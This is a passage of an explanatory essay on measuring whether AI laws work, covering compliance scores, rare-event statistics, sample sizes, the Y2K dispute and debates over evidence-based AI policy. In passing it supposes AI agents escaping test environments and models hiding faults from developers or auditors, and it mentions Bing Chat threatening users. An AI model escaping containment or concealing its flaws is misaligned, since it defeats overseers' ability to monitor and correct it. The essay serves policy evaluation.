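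All ten candidates the second group targeted in the general election lost. The Democrats backed by the first group won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Since Democrats gained more than 40 House seats overall, it is hard to tell how much the money mattered. The new Congress will have to decide whether its AI bills deal with catastrophe, corporate power or both, and these two groups of supporters may disagree.

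## How anyone could tell whether the measures worked

If the new Congress passes an AI law, people will soon ask whether it is working. Suppose the law requires chatbots to show a crisis line's number to anyone who mentions suicide. "Working" could then mean four things:

- **Compliance.** Companies show the number.
- **Changed behavior.** Companies show it to people who would not otherwise have seen it. A company that already displayed the number can comply without changing anything.
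- **Less harm.** Fewer chatbot users hurt themselves.
- **Cause.** Fewer users hurt themselves because of the law, and not because schools hired more counselors that year.

Evidence of compliance with a measure is easily mistaken for evidence that the measure worked. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for rating countries' AI rules, uses "effectiveness" to mean that a rule's design and implementation are ready, before anyone has observed an outcome. This early check is reasonable, but a country could score highly on effectiveness while its chatbots did as much damage as before.

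### Sixteen companies and their promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights from theft and study risks to society. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the companies on how well they kept these commitments.

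The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 of them, or 76%, and settled the rest by discussing them with their coauthors.

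The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with four. These scores are about compliance, and only the part of it that companies chose to publish. Some of the detailed results show why they are poor evidence that the commitments changed anything:

| Result | Another explanation |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies reported what their models can do | They want to attract customers |
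| 14 companies scored 100% on labeling AI-made audio and images | Eight of the 16 made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to label |
| Ten or eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights | Some may keep their security measures secret |
| The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45% | The early signers may already have been doing what they promised |

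The count is "ten or eleven" because Wang and colleagues score Palantir at zero in their text and at 100% in their detailed results. Using the higher score raises the average for protecting weights from 17% to 23%.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed what they did. The same question will come up with the 2026 White House accord. For example, Anthropic already had METR's evaluators inside the company when it promised to hire an external auditor.

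### How much a quiet year proves

Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, and that a new law may or may not have cut it to 0.5%. Both figures are invented. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 0.99 if the law did nothing and 0.995 if it worked, so a quiet year is 0.995 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.005, times as likely if the law worked. Each further quiet year multiplies the odds by the same amount. To reach odds of ten to one that the law worked, starting from even odds, would take *n* quiet years, where

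(0.995 ÷ 0.99)ⁿ = 10

*n* = log 10 ÷ log (0.995 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 457

After ten years without a catastrophe, someone who began undecided would be only 51% confident that the law had worked. Even at the lower risk, the chance of getting through the full 457 years without one is about 10%. A catastrophe is twice as likely in any given year if the law did nothing, so seeing one would shift the odds toward that conclusion by only two to one.

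Quiet years are also weak evidence that the risk is low in the first place. Medical researchers have the same problem when a small trial produces no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give a formula for the highest risk that is still plausible after *n* trials without an event, at 95% confidence:

highest plausible risk = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

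Ten quiet years in a row would rule out only an annual risk above about 26%. At a risk of 26% a year, such a run would still happen about one time in twenty, which is the usual cutoff for ruling something out. Ruling out a risk above 1% a year would take about 300 quiet years, and that assumes the risk stays the same while AI changes.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it in 1986. By Carter and Woolson's formula, nine successes can't rule out a failure rate as high as 28%.

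### Common errors and national rank

Common errors are much easier to study. Suppose a chatbot gives an unsafe answer to 10% of messages from distressed teenagers, and a regulator hopes that a new rule will cut this to 5%. Researchers need enough conversations to tell a real improvement from luck. A standard formula gives the number they need in each group, one from before the rule and one from after:

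*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95)]² ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 435

The square roots measure how much the results would vary by chance, and 0.075 is the average of the two error rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.842 gives researchers an 80% chance of noticing the improvement if it is real. They would expect about 44 unsafe answers in the first group and 22 in the second. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 10% to 7.5%, would take about 2,000 conversations in each group.

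Testers could run 870 conversations in days, though they would first have to agree on what makes an answer unsafe. They would also need a comparison, such as chatbots the rule doesn't cover, because a better model released in the meantime could also make answers safer.

Officials can measure competitiveness every year, for instance with CAISI's estimate of how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones. It is harder to tell why competitiveness changed. If the lag shrinks from eight months to five in the year after audits become mandatory, opponents will blame the audits. But Chinese developers may have obtained more chips or found better training methods, and no one can observe what the lag would have been without the audits.

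Researchers can sometimes estimate the most that audits could have contributed to a change. If company records show that audits delayed each release by two weeks, that delay accounts for about a sixth of the three-month change. This limit is only approximate, because the audits may also have distracted the company's own researchers in ways that don't show up in release dates.

### Near misses and other early signs

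Catastrophes are so rare that regulators can learn little from a few years without one. They could learn far more by counting the events that might lead to one. Suppose AI agents break out of their test environments 40 times one year and 20 times the next. If the escapes are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 70.

Voluntary reports would be a poor basis for counting early signs of a catastrophe, as they are in aviation and, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, in drug safety. The early signs must also have the same causes as the catastrophe, because a rule might stop clumsy escapes and do nothing about a model that can hide from its developer.

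A trial of AI's usefulness to amateur biologists shows how researchers can choose an early sign carefully. In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models, some of which lacked biological safeguards. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results. Some were virologists or biosecurity experts, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

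| | Completed all three tasks, internet only | Completed all three tasks, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters had also stated in advance how different results would change their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the actual results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Based on their answers, the median would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%.

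Committing to an interpretation beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. But the trial was small, with about five successes without AI and four with it. Detecting a doubling from 7% to 14% would have taken around 300 people in each group. The models also date from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

Experts can estimate the effect of a safeguard directly, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

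These two figures give a regulator the comparison it wants, with and without the measure, but they are experts' judgments. Confirming the difference at odds of ten to one would take about 270 years without such an event. Most of the same experts thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

### Comparing places, and the Year 2000 dispute

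When states adopt a rule at different dates, researchers can compare what happened in each:

effect = change where the rule applies − change where it does not

Suppose a hiring tool's wrongful rejection rate falls from 10% to 6% in a state with a new law and from 10% to 9% elsewhere. If the rate would have changed by the same amount in both places without the law, the law reduced it by three percentage points rather than four.

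Comparing states with and without AI safety laws works badly for frontier AI. The laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly cover the same few companies, and a company that secures a model for California has also secured it for Ohio. The comparison might therefore find no difference between the states even if California's law worked very well.

A similar dispute arose over computer repairs for the year 2000. Many older programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on the problem, and only minor failures followed. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) judged the spending necessary. The economist Quiggin (2004) concluded in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money spent worldwide had been wasted.

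Quiggin's main evidence was that countries such as Italy had done much less and had hardly any trouble. The committee thought these countries had learned from the ones that started early, and had done more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realized. Quiggin replied that Australia could have waited and copied others too. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* points out that the £1.6 million often cited as the Italian government's spending covered only the running costs of a coordinating body. Italy was therefore a less useful comparison than it seemed.

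In early 1999 the committee reported, in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, that half of small and medium-sized businesses had not yet addressed the problem. Few of them reported failures in 2000, so Quiggin argued that fixing most systems as they failed would have been enough.

Some of the evidence arrived early enough for people to change their plans. One consultancy expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, but nobody reported a failure in a critical system that year. After tests late in the year, the expected failure rate for chips built into equipment fell from 2–3% to 0.001%. But one American state reportedly left three computers unrepaired as an experiment, and they shut down on January 1.

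Some repairs were clearly needed, but Quiggin makes a good case that a cheaper program would have been enough. Neither side was neutral, because the committee had urged people to prepare and Quiggin had been a public skeptic before the date. Quiggin also complained that nobody had seriously evaluated the program afterward. Australia's effort cost an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, but the official account of it was 17 pages long and did not weigh costs against benefits.

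An AI law followed by several quiet years could start the same kind of argument.

### Deciding in advance and testing the measure

Legislators could limit that argument by writing down beforehand what would count as success. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends specifying how each harm arises, where a rule is supposed to interrupt it, and what evidence would distinguish rival explanations. If a law's supporters believe that agents escape because companies monitor them poorly, they can predict that escapes will fall where monitoring improves. If escapes don't fall there, their explanation was probably wrong or incomplete.

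An expiry date would force a legislature to review the evidence, because the law would lapse unless members voted to renew it. But opponents could end a useful law by delaying the vote. The review also needs staff who will still be there to do it. The Senate's Year 2000 committee disbanded on schedule on February 29, 2000, the day it issued its final report, so it could not carry out a longer evaluation.

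Regulators can also test a measure deliberately. For example, they could hide 20 faults in a model before an audit and count how many the auditors find. If the auditors find 12, they catch about 60% of faults. If they also find nine real faults, there are probably about 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 real ones, six of them still undetected. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which may be optimistic if the model is hiding something.

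### Should governments wait for evidence?

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding evidence before regulating, as Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047, can keep governments from getting that evidence. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A tester can easily spot a chatbot that insults an ethnic group, but may miss one that consistently describes its members in slightly less flattering terms. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation.

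Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers work. In food, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they consider it a reason to adopt process regulation right away. Their 15 measures for collecting evidence include model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reporting. As of February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one of them, a government AI institute.

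Their targets included a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, who wanted a "high evidentiary standard" for risks before governments adopted "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues found the article's proposals too vague and objected that five of its authors had not disclosed their ties to companies.

In July 2025, Bommasani and a slightly larger group published more specific proposals and listed such ties. They acknowledged that people had used calls for evidence to justify doing nothing. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also recommended agreeing in advance on how to respond to particular evidence, so that people who disagree about when it will appear can still work together on the response.

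By then, the two groups disagreed more about whom to collect evidence from than about whether to collect it. Bommasani and colleagues warned against relying entirely on training compute or cost to decide which developers have duties. Casper and colleagues think a crude threshold does little harm in a process rule, because the worst result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

Casper and colleagues also describe their 15 measures as "fully risk-agnostic", meaning the measures don't favor one kind of risk over another. That is doubtful for incident reporting, because the definition of an incident determines which evidence officials get, as SB 53 showed.

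### One reporting duty with three criteria

Suppose a state requires developers, from January 1, 2028, to report any serious failure of a safeguard within five days of discovering it, whether or not anyone is hurt. Examples would include an agent leaving its test environment, a chatbot giving a minor instructions for self-harm, and an outsider copying a model's weights. The legislature could attach a different test of success to each aim:

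| | Preventing catastrophe | Reducing present harms | National competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Developers report all 30 staged escapes on time | Unsafe answers to simulated teenagers in distress fall from 10% to 5% or less, with no similar fall at exempt developers | Reporting delays new models by less than a week on average |
| Data source | A state team that stages the escapes without warning the employees on duty | Outside testers, who question chatbots in late 2027 and again in late 2028 | Developers' dated release plans and records, checked by an auditor |
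| Review date | January 2029, then yearly | March 2029 | July 2028 |
| If developers miss the target | Require better monitoring of agents | Consider a safety standard for chatbots | Simplify the form but keep the definition of a failure |

Staging escapes provides 30 trials in a year, compared with one from waiting for catastrophes. If developers report all 30, Carter and Woolson's formula gives an upper limit of about 10% on the share of escapes they would miss. A single miss would raise that limit to about 15%. These trials would show whether officials hear about escapes, but not how much the reporting duty reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Anyone who supports the duty for that reason would have to accept that nobody can measure the reduction by 2029.

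The chatbot tests need more than 435 conversations in each group, because comparing two changes involves more chance variation than measuring one. About 1,000 would be enough for each of the four groups (exempt and non-exempt developers, before and after the measures). The comparison would still be imperfect, because exempt developers are probably smaller.

The state would also have to require developers to keep logs of their agents' actions. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, since the documents can be used against the companies in court.

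Supporters could accept all three criteria without agreeing on which matters most. But they should decide before 2028 what to do if the criteria conflict, for example if better monitoring catches more escapes but delays new models by a month.
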